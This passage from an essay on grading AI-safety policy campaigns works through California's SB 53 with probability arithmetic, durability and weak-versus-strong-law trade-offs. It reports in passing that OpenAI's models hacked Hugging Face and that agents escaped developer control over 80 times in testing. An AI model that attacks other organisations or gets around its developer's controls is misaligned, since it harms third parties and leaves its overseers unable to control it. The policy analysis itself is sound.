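The two methods also lead to different advice. Raising implementation from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the chance of success to 0.168, while raising adoption from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise it only to 0.112. Both changes would raise the average equally, so a funder who relied on the average would have no reason to prefer the more useful one.

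Once legislators take up the bill, the agenda stage drops out of the calculation and the estimate rises to 0.12. Once the governor signs it, the estimate rises to 0.2. A campaign that reports the signing as complete success is in effect setting the estimate to 1, although there is still an 80% chance that the law will not deliver its benefits.

Only one of the nine conditions, condition 9, concerns implementation, and Redstone treats it as something a campaign can do little about in the short term. Redstone measures a campaign's contribution as the difference between the chance of success with it and without it. The Western Energy Project, which wanted to limit oil shale leasing on public land, raised the estimated chance from about one in five to about one in two, a contribution of about 30 percentage points. After a law passes, only condition 9 still counts, so if a campaign cannot change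 it, the campaign's contribution must be zero, even if it persuades the legislature to pay for twenty inspectors.

The consultants accept that their conditions suit campaigns to adopt a policy, and that campaigns to implement an existing one need a different balance. Arabella Advisors later built on their work with a seven-part framework that covers implementation and lasting change as well as passage. For a law like SB 53, a grader could replace condition 9 with the six questions about the duty, its coverage, detection, powers, penalties and money.

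Averaging those six answers would bring back the problem that multiplication avoids. An office with perfect legal powers and no staff would get a middling score, even though it could not enforce anything. A fatal gap should instead cap the score for the whole stage.

Users of the framework also have to choose how to turn scores into probabilities. A score of 3 out of 5 becomes 0.6 if they divide by five, but 0.5 if they count the lowest score as zero. For a campaign that scores 3 at every stage, the overall probability is then 0.216 or 0.125. Two funders who agree on every score could report different probabilities, so they should publish the conversion along with the result.

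### Why long chains look hopeless

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can make success look less likely than it is. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied a federal economic development programme in Oakland, California, that achieved much less than its backers had hoped. They counted 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each had a 99% chance, the chance of getting all 70 would be about 49%. At 95% each, it would be about 3%.

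This calculation assumes that every decision is independent and every refusal is final. Bowen relaxed the independence assumption in a 1982 reply, which makes the calculated chance of success much higher (Alexander, 1989, *Improbable Implementation*). Officials can ask again after a refusal, or combine several approvals into one. Early agreements can also make later ones easier, because people are more willing to join a policy that seems to be going ahead.

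These changes can greatly improve the odds. If each agreement has only a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 70 is less than one in a thousand. If officials can ask once more after each refusal, with the same 90% chance, the chance of each agreement rises to 99% and the chance of all 70 returns to about 49%. If they could instead combine the 70 agreements into seven packages, each with a 99% chance, the chance of getting them all would be about 93%.

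If a law passes without enforcement money, the campaign behind it can ask again the next year, because legislatures pass a new budget every year. A campaign with a 20% chance of winning the money each year has about a 49% chance of winning it at least once in three years. The real chance is probably lower, since a legislature that refused once may refuse again for the same reasons. Still, a grader who treats the first refusal as final will underrate a campaign that keeps asking.

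Alexander concluded that the original result depended on its assumptions and calculations, and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. The same objection applies to Redstone's estimates. Errors compound less over three stages than over 70 agreements, but if a funder overestimates each of three likelihoods by a quarter, the product will be almost twice what it should be.

Multiplying the likelihoods is still right for a forecast if each one assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. In the invented case, 0.2 should be the chance of implementation if this bill passes. That chance could be lower than for most bills if the sponsors had to give up the enforcement money to win the last few votes.

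### What a law is worth after it passes

Redstone treats implementation as something that either happens or does not, but most laws work to some degree. A grader can estimate the value of a law after enactment with a simple formula:

value = coverage × change in compliance × durability × contribution

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of the relevant companies, models and events to which the duty applies | 0.8 |
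| Change in compliance | The rise in the share of duties that covered companies meet, compared with what they would have met without the law | 0.10 |
| Durability | The share of a chosen period, such as ten years, for which the rise lasts | 0.7 |
| Contribution | The share of this result that would not have happened without the campaign | 0.3 |

These values give a score of 0.0168. A score of 1 would mean that the campaign alone had moved every relevant company from no compliance to full compliance for ten years, and the invented campaign has achieved about 1.7% of that. The campaign might still be a good use of money if it was cheap and the danger is great.

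The change in compliance is the easiest term to get wrong, because a before-and-after comparison includes improvements that companies would have made anyway. The grader should weight serious duties more heavily than minor ones, because publishing a contact address late matters much less than hiding an incident.

If funded enforcement raises the change in compliance from 0.10 to 0.30, the value triples from 0.0168 to 0.0504. If the law has no funding yet, but there is a 20% chance that the legislature will provide it later, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.0168 + 0.2 × 0.0504, or about 0.0235.

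That estimate is somewhat generous because it assumes that the money would come early enough to matter for all ten years, and that the campaign deserves the same share of credit for the extra compliance as for the rest. If someone else wins the funding and the campaign deserves only a tenth of the credit for the extra 20 points, the value with funding is 0.028 and the expected value falls to about 0.019.

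The formula leaves out costs, side effects and any influence on laws elsewhere. Most seriously, it omits how much compliance reduces risk, if at all. Suppose full compliance with one law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 5%, and with another by 0.1%. Both laws could score 0.0168, although the first would be worth fifty times as much. Even a law that made the public less safe could get the same score.

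Another California law shows that compliance can achieve little. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about the data they used to train their AI systems. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents, but in varying detail. OpenAI's is short and includes statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google's is similarly brief and covers all its generative AI services. A grader who counted documents would record a large change in compliance, even though readers would have learned very little about what was in the data.

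### Four ways to combine the same scores

Three invented campaigns show how much the choice of method can matter. The first wins a statute, but the state gives the enforcer almost no staff and few companies change anything. The second persuades several companies to pledge that outsiders will test their models. A small watchdog follows up, and the companies keep about half of what they promised. The third backs a bill to require outside testing. Legislators reject it, but the debate leads large customers to demand tests, and most developers start running them.

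| Stage | Unenforced statute | Half-kept pledge | Failed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Decision | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Enforcement capacity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Changed practice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The pledge gets only 0.5 for the decision because the companies can withdraw it. A grader could combine these scores by taking the average, the product, the lowest score or the last stage that scores at least 0.5.

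| Rule | Unenforced statute | Half-kept pledge | Failed bill | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage reached | Decision | Decision | Changed practice | Failed bill |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | Unenforced statute |
| Weakest stage | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | Half-kept pledge |
| Product | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0 | Half-kept pledge |

Each campaign ranks first under at least one rule. The statute has the highest average because its two perfect early scores make up for two very low later ones. The failed bill ranks first when campaigns are graded by the last stage they reached, but this rule depends heavily on the cut-off. If the grader lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4, the pledge also reaches the "changed practice" stage and ties for first place.

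The weakest stage and the product give the same ranking here, but they can differ. Suppose the state hires a full enforcement staff, which raises the statute's enforcement capacity to 1.0, but companies' practices stay at 0.1. The statute's product rises to 0.1, above the pledge's 0.048. Its weakest stage is still 0.1, so the pledge still ranks higher by weakest stage. A campaign can use its weakest stage to decide where to work next, but that measure ignores improvements at other stages. The product gives low grades to campaigns that do moderately well at every stage.

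Both rules give the failed bill zero, which is plainly wrong because the developers are running the tests. Multiplication suits forecasts, where a campaign has to get through each stage before it can reach the next. Once the results are known, multiplying by an earlier failure discards an effect that the grader has observed. It makes more sense to grade the changed practice directly (0.6 for the bill, 0.4 for the pledge and 0.1 for the statute) and use the earlier stages to explain how the change came about and how long it may last.

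### Grading SB 53 in late 2026

The scores below are judgements on a scale from 0 to 1, as of late November 2026. Another careful grader could reasonably differ by 0.2 on most of them. Where the evidence is too weak for a score, the table gives a plausible range.

| Stage | Judgement | Main evidence | Confidence | When to regrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 1.0 | The legislature debated and passed two bills on frontier AI | High | No need |
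| Access | 0.7 | The sponsors worked on the bill, but have no assured role in carrying it out | Medium | July 2027 |
| Enactment | 1.0 for passing a law, 0.6 for getting what the sponsors asked for | The governor signed it, after legislators had removed audits and narrowed several duties | High for the first, medium for the second | No need |
| Enforcement capacity | 0.4 | The attorney general can sue, but the enacted budget is unconfirmed and Cal OES has no listed power to inspect companies | Low | Once someone checks the 2026–27 budget, then July 2027 |
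| Compliance | Not yet known, perhaps 0.3 to 0.8 | Companies have published frameworks, but watchdogs dispute whether OpenAI follows its own | Low | 31 March 2027 |
| Changed practice | Not yet known, perhaps 0 to 0.3 | The leading developers already published frameworks before the law | Low | 31 March 2027, then January 2028 |
| Durability | Not yet known, perhaps 0.3 to 0.8 | Other states have similar laws, but the federal government wants to replace state rules | Low | July 2027 |

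Enactment needs two scores, one for whether a law passed and one for how closely it matches what was requested. The second score, 0.6, compares the act with what its sponsors asked for in 2025. It would be lower if the standard were SB 1047, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the act as a pared-down successor to that bill.

The score for enforcement capacity depends mostly on the budget. A score of 0.6 would be fair if the legislature approved all ten positions, and 0.2 if it approved none. The California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI does not raise the score yet, because the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only laws other than SB 53. However, one of those laws, the Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful business practices, so lawyers can sometimes use it to pursue breaches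 of other statutes. A grader should search the whole complaint for SB 53 before recording that the law plays no part in the case.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The state's lawyers may have chosen other laws because they thought SB 53 did not cover the attack, or that a breach would be harder to prove. They may also have cared less about penalties than about the order they requested, which would make OpenAI change how it tests models. No court has ruled on any of this.

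The complaint also bears on coverage, because it alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires a report of a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so probably few of these cases, if any, were reportable on that ground. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the extent of any violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". This is one side's claim, but it comes from the official who enforces California's AI transparency law, almost eleven months after the law's duties began. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. It also told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem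 every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Compliance stays at "not yet known" partly because the most specific complaint is hard to resolve. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune's reporting, describes the complaint, which the Midas Project made in September. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, under which each new model is to get a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

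OpenAI said it complied with the law and had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit the rules. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. An outsider can check that the levels are missing from the published documents, but not whether OpenAI assigned them internally. A grader should score assignment and publication separately, and mark the missing levels as a breach only if the framework or the act requires OpenAI to publish them.

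*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted this kind of difficulty. It argued that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The group wants stronger rules, which gives it a reason to criticize the act, but events so far have mostly fitted its prediction.

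Graders should be careful with ready-made compliance scores. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and real-world cases, marks Mistral AI's documents for its Mixtral model as violating SB 53 because they said little about safety testing. But Mistral released Mixtral in late 2023, almost two years before the governor signed the act, and the dataset cites a passage from the legislature's findings, which impose no duties. Graders can use the example as evidence of what a less open developer published before the law, but they shouldn't count it as a breach.

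Durability depends partly on the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that seeks a uniform national AI policy and discourages state regulation. Broadband Breakfast described the order as a threat to California's SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. If California weakened its act, those laws might keep companies' practices in place, but they would offer much less protection against a federal law that overrode all three.

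The dates for regrading depend on when new evidence should arrive. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, the state's first annual reports are due from 1 January 2027, and waiting until the end of March allows for some delay. By July, California should have the first budget under its new governor, which will show whether the governor wants to keep paying for enforcement.

### One number or a profile

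The value formula can be applied to SB 53, but only with wide ranges. Coverage might be from 0.4 to 0.8, because the publishing duties reach the main developers while the incident duty misses most losses of control. Plausible ranges for the other terms are 0.02 to 0.20 for the change in compliance, 0.4 to 0.8 for durability and 0.2 to 0.5 for the campaign's contribution. Multiplying the lowest values gives about 0.0006, and multiplying the highest gives 0.064, about a hundred times as much. All four terms are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the true range is probably narrower, but any single figure would still look far more exact than the evidence allows.

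Redstone has a reasonable argument for using numbers anyway. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in 2011 that policymaking is too chaotic for funders to predict the fate of campaigns, so they should judge the skill of advocates instead. Barkhorn and his colleagues answered in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that advocates' instincts are unreliable too. For example, someone who has just won with a publicity campaign may overrate publicity next time. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop good intuition only through long practice with events regular enough to predict, and that simple formulas often predict well.

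That is a good reason to make every grader answer the same questions, but a weaker reason to trust the result, because the same experts supply the scores that go into the formula. The article describes several campaigns in which the framework helped, but does not report how often campaigns with an estimated 70% chance succeeded. According to the article, the estimates generally have large margins of error and should start a discussion rather than end it.

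A profile of the stages is therefore a better record than an average or product, which would hide the differences between them. From the SB 53 table, a donor can see that another $100,000 spent on drafting would do little for this law, while the same money might pay for someone to follow the budget and check companies' documents. Readers who disagree with one judgement in a profile can also replace it without redoing the rest.

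Donors still have to choose between campaigns, and a profile with seven entries makes it easy to favour the one they already liked. They can limit this bias by deciding which result matters before looking at the scores. A funder that cares about companies' conduct could rank campaigns by how much each is expected to change it, with a range for each estimate, and use the profile to understand the ranking. If the ranges overlap heavily, the funder should treat the campaigns as tied and choose by cost or by the quality of their plans for the next stage.

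### When the answer is not yet known

Graders have to account for unknown results without treating them as failures. SB 53 has scores for four stages and none for the other three. Averaging the four known scores, with 1.0 for enactment, gives 0.78, which is flattering because the known stages are mostly the early ones. Counting the unknown stages as zero gives 0.44, which would penalize the law for being new and for keeping incident reports confidential. If all three unknown stages scored 1.0, the average would be 0.87.

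Ignoring unknown stages would also reward campaigns for not checking whether their laws are followed. A group that never checked compliance would keep its average of 0.78, while a group that paid for a check and found a score of 0.3 would see its average fall to 0.68. But counting unknown stages as zero would lead funders to abandon new laws before anyone could tell whether they worked.

It helps to record why the answer is unknown. In November 2026, the Carnegie report that Ziosi helped to write still described California as just beginning implementation. The state had to decide, among other things, which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. For questions that depend on those choices, "too early" is a fair entry. For incident reports, "confidential until 2027" is more accurate. For the enacted budget,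 the right entry is "nobody has checked", though the grader or the campaign could check it in an afternoon.

The grader should also set a date for reassessing each unknown entry. If the Office of Emergency Services has published its first report by 31 March 2027, the grader can replace some of the unknowns with evidence. If it has published nothing, the grader should record that the state has missed one of its duties under the act and lower the score for enforcement capacity. Companies' compliance would stay unknown, because the agency's failure to publish a report does not show that companies failed to send theirs.

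## Where staged scales give the wrong answer

A grader who records every unknown honestly and rechecks it on the right date can still misjudge a campaign. Staged scales are based on the assumptions that results arrive roughly in order and that a campaign keeps what it has won, and both are often wrong. Some important results also don't have a stage on the scale. And a campaign that knows how a funder will grade it may change what it asks for.

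### Practice without a law

A staged scale may be wrong to rate a campaign whose bill fails as having stopped halfway. Meyer's *Social Movements and Public Policy* (2003), a review of research on protest and policymaking, starts from the premise that policy does not follow the linear steps in textbooks. Most policy areas stay in stalemate for years, then change quickly when the small network of officials and organisations that controls them loses members or has to admit new ones.

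The campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the United States Constitution, skipped a stage in this way. Congress approved the amendment in 1972, but only 35 of the 38 states required had ratified it by the 1982 deadline. The seven-stage sequence would show success on agenda and access but none on enactment. Yet Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt point out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the campaign led to changes through the courts that achieved much of what it wanted.

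A grader can avoid this mistake by first listing the changes in conduct over the period, whether or not a law required them, and then looking for the cause of each one. Campaigns will be tempted to claim credit for every improvement, so the grader should ask for dated evidence linking the campaign to the change, such as a court judgment that adopts a legal argument the campaign had made.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows why the link matters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and also held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's models had just hacked another company, which is enough to explain the pause, and two weeks is too short to count as a routine. Groups that campaign for pauses would therefore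 have weak evidence if they listed this as changed practice without a law. They would have better evidence if OpenAI adopted a rule for when to stop training and followed it the next time.

A low stage is also a poor predictor of what a campaign will achieve. Teles and Schmitt give the example of "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that kept gay Americans from serving openly in the military. Congress voted to repeal it in 2010, after years of quiet persuasion and lawsuits during which a grader would have seen little progress. This problem has no real fix, because a stage shows how far a campaign has got but doesn't show when the next opportunity will come.

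### Laws that go backwards

A campaign keeps its mark for enactment even if legislators later postpone the law or replace it.

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Over the ten years from August 2026, the first delay removes 16 of the 120 months in which the duties could have done any good, or about 13%.

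Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That is a fair point, since companies may comply better with a clear duty in 2027 than with a vague one in 2026. The same amending law added bans, starting in December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. So a grader has to follow each duty separately instead of scoring the whole act as moving forwards or backwards.

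In May 2024 Colorado's governor signed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care that high-risk AI systems did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. The duties were to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to the end of June and then, in May 2026, replaced the act with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. The original duties therefore never took effect. A funder that ended its evaluation in 2024 would still have the law recorded as a success.

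The federal government could undo state laws without any state legislator changing their mind. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 cannot do this by itself, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state's law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how, in early June 2026, the White House issued another order on advanced AI, two House members from different parties circulated a draft Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law. In late August, The Next Web still described Congress as deadlocked.

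A federal law that overrode SB 53 would not necessarily be a defeat for its sponsors. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national regime, with the federal government leading tests of the most advanced models, on the grounds that no state could match its expertise and access. If Congress gave a federal testing body real powers and money, the public could end up better protected than under SB 53. If Congress cancelled the state duties and replaced them with nothing, the loss would be complete. A grader who tracks what developers are required to do, rather than whether SB 53 survives, will score these two outcomes differently.

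| Law | What happened after enactment | What to enter now |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Enacted, not yet in force |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Postponed, then replaced | Enacted, durability zero, with a separate grade for the new act |
| California's SB 53 | In force, under federal threat | Enacted and in force, durability uncertain |

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied why some reforms last. Teles and Schmitt summarise his idea of "policy durability" as whether a reform sticks or becomes a platform for further change. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which lowered tax rates and closed many loopholes, looked momentous, but Congress gradually undid it. Airline deregulation survived strong early opposition. Airlines had built their businesses around the freedom to choose routes and fares, and Congress had abolished the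 agency that used to control both, so reversing deregulation would have been expensive. Few people had a similar stake in a simple tax code.

Durability also depends on whether the policy or its result is supposed to last. Teles and Schmitt's other example of success, the trading of permits to emit sulphur dioxide, looked secure when they wrote in 2011. Two years later the economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins described how court rulings and newer regulations had all but ended the market. But the air stayed cleaner, because other rules now limited the pollution.

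Patashnik's work suggests asking of any new law who would lose something if legislators repealed it. SB 53 has a few possible defenders. Developers that already publish careful safety reports may not want rivals to stop publishing theirs, and the auditing laws that California passed in 2026 could create firms with an interest in more oversight. But the state office that receives the incident reports is tiny, and it has not yet given the public anything people would miss. The grader should ask the question again each year and let the durability score fall as well as rise.

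### Weak laws and the demand for stronger ones

A more serious objection is that a weak law can make a strong one less likely. The classic version of this argument is in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) by the political scientist Murray Edelman (not Lauren Edelman, who studied employers). He looked at American regulation of business and saw that large, unorganised groups such as consumers often got a statute in stirring language, while well-organised companies kept most of what was at stake. The statute reassured people that the government was protecting them, so they stopped pressing for more, while the companies kept lobbying the agency.

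If Edelman is right, an unenforced law can be worse than a failed bill, because it uses up the public demand that might have produced an enforced one. A staged scale would rank the unenforced law higher.

Meyer gives some support for this. The movement against the Vietnam War lost many of its recruits when the military draft ended in 1972, and the pacifists who had started the movement lost their large audience. When American feminists campaigned against rape, the government took up the issue as a matter of public safety and employed some of them to provide services, and organising around the wider inequality of women became harder. Meyer concludes that a government can make further mobilisation much harder without satisfying even most of a movement's members. But Edelman's argument needs cases in which people stopped campaigning after gaining nothing, and these were real concessions, so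 people may have stopped because they got what they wanted.

Teles and Schmitt add that a small law often convinces politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and can exhaust the volunteers who fought for it. Even an early win that few people notice may alert opponents, who then organise against the next one.

The opposite argument is that a weak first law makes a stronger one easier to pass, because it gives legislators definitions to amend and an office to expand. Meyer mentions the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which came out of the civil rights movement. The commission first served Black Americans and later became useful to other ethnic minorities and to women. Teles and Schmitt cite the welfare reforms that American states tried in the 1980s and early 1990s, which encouraged national politicians to attempt something bigger. The Carnegie report that Ziosi helped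 to write calls SB 53 a "critical first step" in this sense.

People make both arguments about company pledges too. Pledges can head off legislation. According to Transformer, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom in 2025 to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed certain other agreements. In late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which AI bills to sign, leading executives were in Washington endorsing self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Pledges can also become law. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to codify the companies' voluntary commitments. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that it would be the first law to hold companies to those promises. The pledges may also have limited what the law requires, since it demands little that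 the leading companies had not already offered.

A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose a strong law would be worth 10 points and a weak one 1 point. Without the weak law, the strong one has a 30% chance of passing in the next few years, which is worth 3 points. With the weak law in place, the campaign is sure of 1 point and has some chance, *p*, of replacing it with the strong law:

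value with the weak law = 10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

This equals 3 points when *p* is about 22%. So the weak law is worth having unless it cuts the chance of a strong one from 30% to below 22%. If nobody enforces the weak law and it is worth only 0.2 points, the break-even chance rises to almost 29%, so a very small loss of momentum can make the win a mistake.

### The evidence from California

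Wiener made a version of both arguments at the bill's last committee hearing, in September 2025. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he says that the law would send a very loud signal around the country. He also told a sceptical Republican that if the state did nothing and an accident followed, "there will be a strong reaction" that could squelch innovation. He may have meant mainly that the law would help to prevent the accident, but he was also presenting a light law as a way to avoid a heavy one, which is close to what Edelman warned about.

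The accident happened ten months later, and demand continued. In early September 2026, Wiener and other elected officials called for tougher rules (KALW, *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack*, 2026). By November, the state had published its recommendations for a much stronger system.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, it was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the act. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI calling SB 53 an "important foundation". OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security controls.

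This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, though the reports that called it a reversal were partly right. OpenAI strongly opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom never named SB 53.

Supporters of the first-step argument can fairly say that the act made the request easier, because OpenAI could propose amending an existing law whose terms everyone knew. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised parts of the statement but welcomed it because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

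But the hack explains the timing better than the law does. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack a month earlier, and on 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, had called for compulsory disclosure. OpenAI also had its own reasons. It prefers to reach a national standard by having states pass compatible laws that Congress can later adopt, which it calls "reverse federalism". Fortune (2026) reported that the new safeguards were costly and considered what they would mean for competitors. A rule requiring the safeguards could hurt rivals more than OpenAI, although the effect would be smaller if SB 53's revenue threshold continued to exempt small companies.

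The request was also narrow. As quoted by Engadget, OpenAI did not ask for inspectors, higher penalties or a bigger budget for the state, so the amendment could have passed and left enforcement as weak as before. California's legislative session ended ten days later. In November the state's experts were still recommending wider incident reporting, so the gap OpenAI had pointed to apparently remained.

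Evidence from other states is mixed. The Next Web describes the laws in New York and Illinois as stronger than California's, which fits the idea of a first step. But New York's law was originally stricter. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its stricter reporting deadline, but California's weaker law seems to have given Hochul a defensible precedent for lower penalties, though she might have cut them anyway because the industry was also lobbying her.

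Even California's 2026 auditing laws are doubtful evidence for the first-step view, because legislators had introduced both bills before Newsom signed SB 53.

This doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can observe what would have happened in California in 2026 without SB 53. The hack would probably still have caused an outcry. With no law to point to, legislators might have rushed to pass something stronger, or they might have spent the autumn debating definitions. It is also unclear whether a stronger law could have been enacted in 2025. Newsom had vetoed one the year before, after eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Alex Bores, who wrote New York's bill, told Pho that the veto had been a mistake and that governments should not wait for an attack before planning.

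A crisis is also a poor test of Edelman's argument, which is about what happens when nothing dramatic is in the news. The ten quiet months between the signing and the hack would be more informative. A grader could look for these signs then and in later quiet periods:

| Where to look | If the law has quieted demand | If it is a first step |
|---|---|---|
| Debates on stronger bills | Opponents say that SB 53 already deals with the problem, and legislators accept this | Supporters build on its definitions or cite its reports |
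| The campaign | Donors and staff move to other subjects | The sponsors use gaps in the law to recruit support |
| Companies | They cite compliance with SB 53 as a reason to refuse more | They accept additions because the basic system is in place |

### Results with no stage

A scale that measures progress towards a new law has no stage for blocking a harmful bill. In his memoirs, Richard Nixon admitted that antiwar protesters had limited his options in Vietnam. Meyer takes this to mean that they had ruled out the use of nuclear weapons, or at least an effective threat to use them. If so, this was one of the movement's most important achievements. It involved no bill or vote, and the public learned of it years later only because Nixon chose to write about it.

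AI safety groups had a defensive win of their own in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Without that vote, SB 53 might have been pointless. Senators had been negotiating a five-year version until the day before, so the result was less certain than the count makes it look. In August Transformer described the proposal as dead "for now at least", and the December executive order revived the effort in another form.

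A grader can credit a defensive win by estimating how much the campaign reduced a harmful bill's chance of passing. If the bill had a 40% chance and the campaign cut this to 10%, the campaign deserves credit for preventing 30% of the damage the bill would have done. If the bill had only a 2% chance, the campaign can get credit for at most 2% of the damage. Campaigns have an incentive to exaggerate the threats they defeat, so they should write down the estimate and its evidence while the bill is still pending. The grader should also check each year whether the proposal has come back.

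Defensive campaigns get more recognition when they end in a new law. Barkhorn and his colleagues at Redstone describe one in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. In 2005 the US Forest Service opened 44,000 acres of the Wyoming Range to oil and gas leasing, and a coalition of conservationists, hunters, unions and landowners opposed it. Their main ally in Congress, Senator Craig Thomas, died in 2007, and high petrol prices made drilling more popular, but they found another senator to take up their bill. In 2009 Congress protected 1.2 million acres. Redstone estimated the nonprofits' contribution at around 60%. If the coalition had instead persuaded the Forest Service to withdraw the leases, it would have done much the same work without winning a law.

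Staged scales also have no stage for building a group's capacity, which can look like failure. Teles and Schmitt describe organisations that train young advocates and writers, then regularly lose them to more prominent employers. A grant report would show high staff turnover, although the wider movement is gaining skilled people. Funders should record capacity on a separate page, for example by counting how many trainees are still working on AI policy after two years. Adding capacity to the grade for a law would let a group make up for an unenforced statute with a good training programme.

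### Campaigns that work for the grade

Campaigns respond to what funders reward. If a funder rewards enactment, the easiest way for a campaign to improve its grade is to drop the provisions that are keeping the bill from being signed. These are often the enforcement provisions, because companies object most to the parts of a bill that could cost them money.

Suppose a bill with an inspectorate would be worth 10 points and has a 25% chance of becoming law, while the same bill without the inspectorate would be worth 2 points and has an 80% chance. The full bill has the higher expected value, 2.5 points against 1.6, but a campaign that counts only the bills signed into law will choose the weaker one. If the weaker bill were worth 4 points, its expected value would be 3.2 and the compromise would be the better choice. So a concession alone is not evidence that a campaign was seeking credit.

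This makes the late cuts to SB 53 hard to judge. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes them to opponents' concerns. Billen told the committee that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, and said they brought the bill closer to the expert group's advice. The committee then approved the bill 12 to 1. The sponsors had seen a stronger bill vetoed a year earlier, so they had good reason to compromise whether or not any funder was counting laws.

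A campaign can make such choices easier to grade by listing, before the bargaining starts, the provisions it would not give up even to save the bill. If it later drops one, it should explain what changed. If campaigners want to keep the list from their opponents, they can give it to the funder in a sealed file. Funders can also hold back part of the grade until someone has checked the first enforcement budget.

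Grading campaigns on compliance creates the opposite temptation, which is to ask for duties that companies can hardly fail to meet. SB 53 includes some, such as publishing each model's release date and languages. A company can put this information in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with their models. A campaign that asked only for duties like these could soon report almost perfect compliance.

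A baseline guards against this. If 95% of companies already met a duty, the law can raise compliance by at most five percentage points. It also helps to wait until the campaign has finished before choosing which duties to check, so that it can't concentrate on those. These measures only reduce the problem. A campaign graded on changed practice may still choose companies that were about to change anyway.

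### Judging the advocates instead

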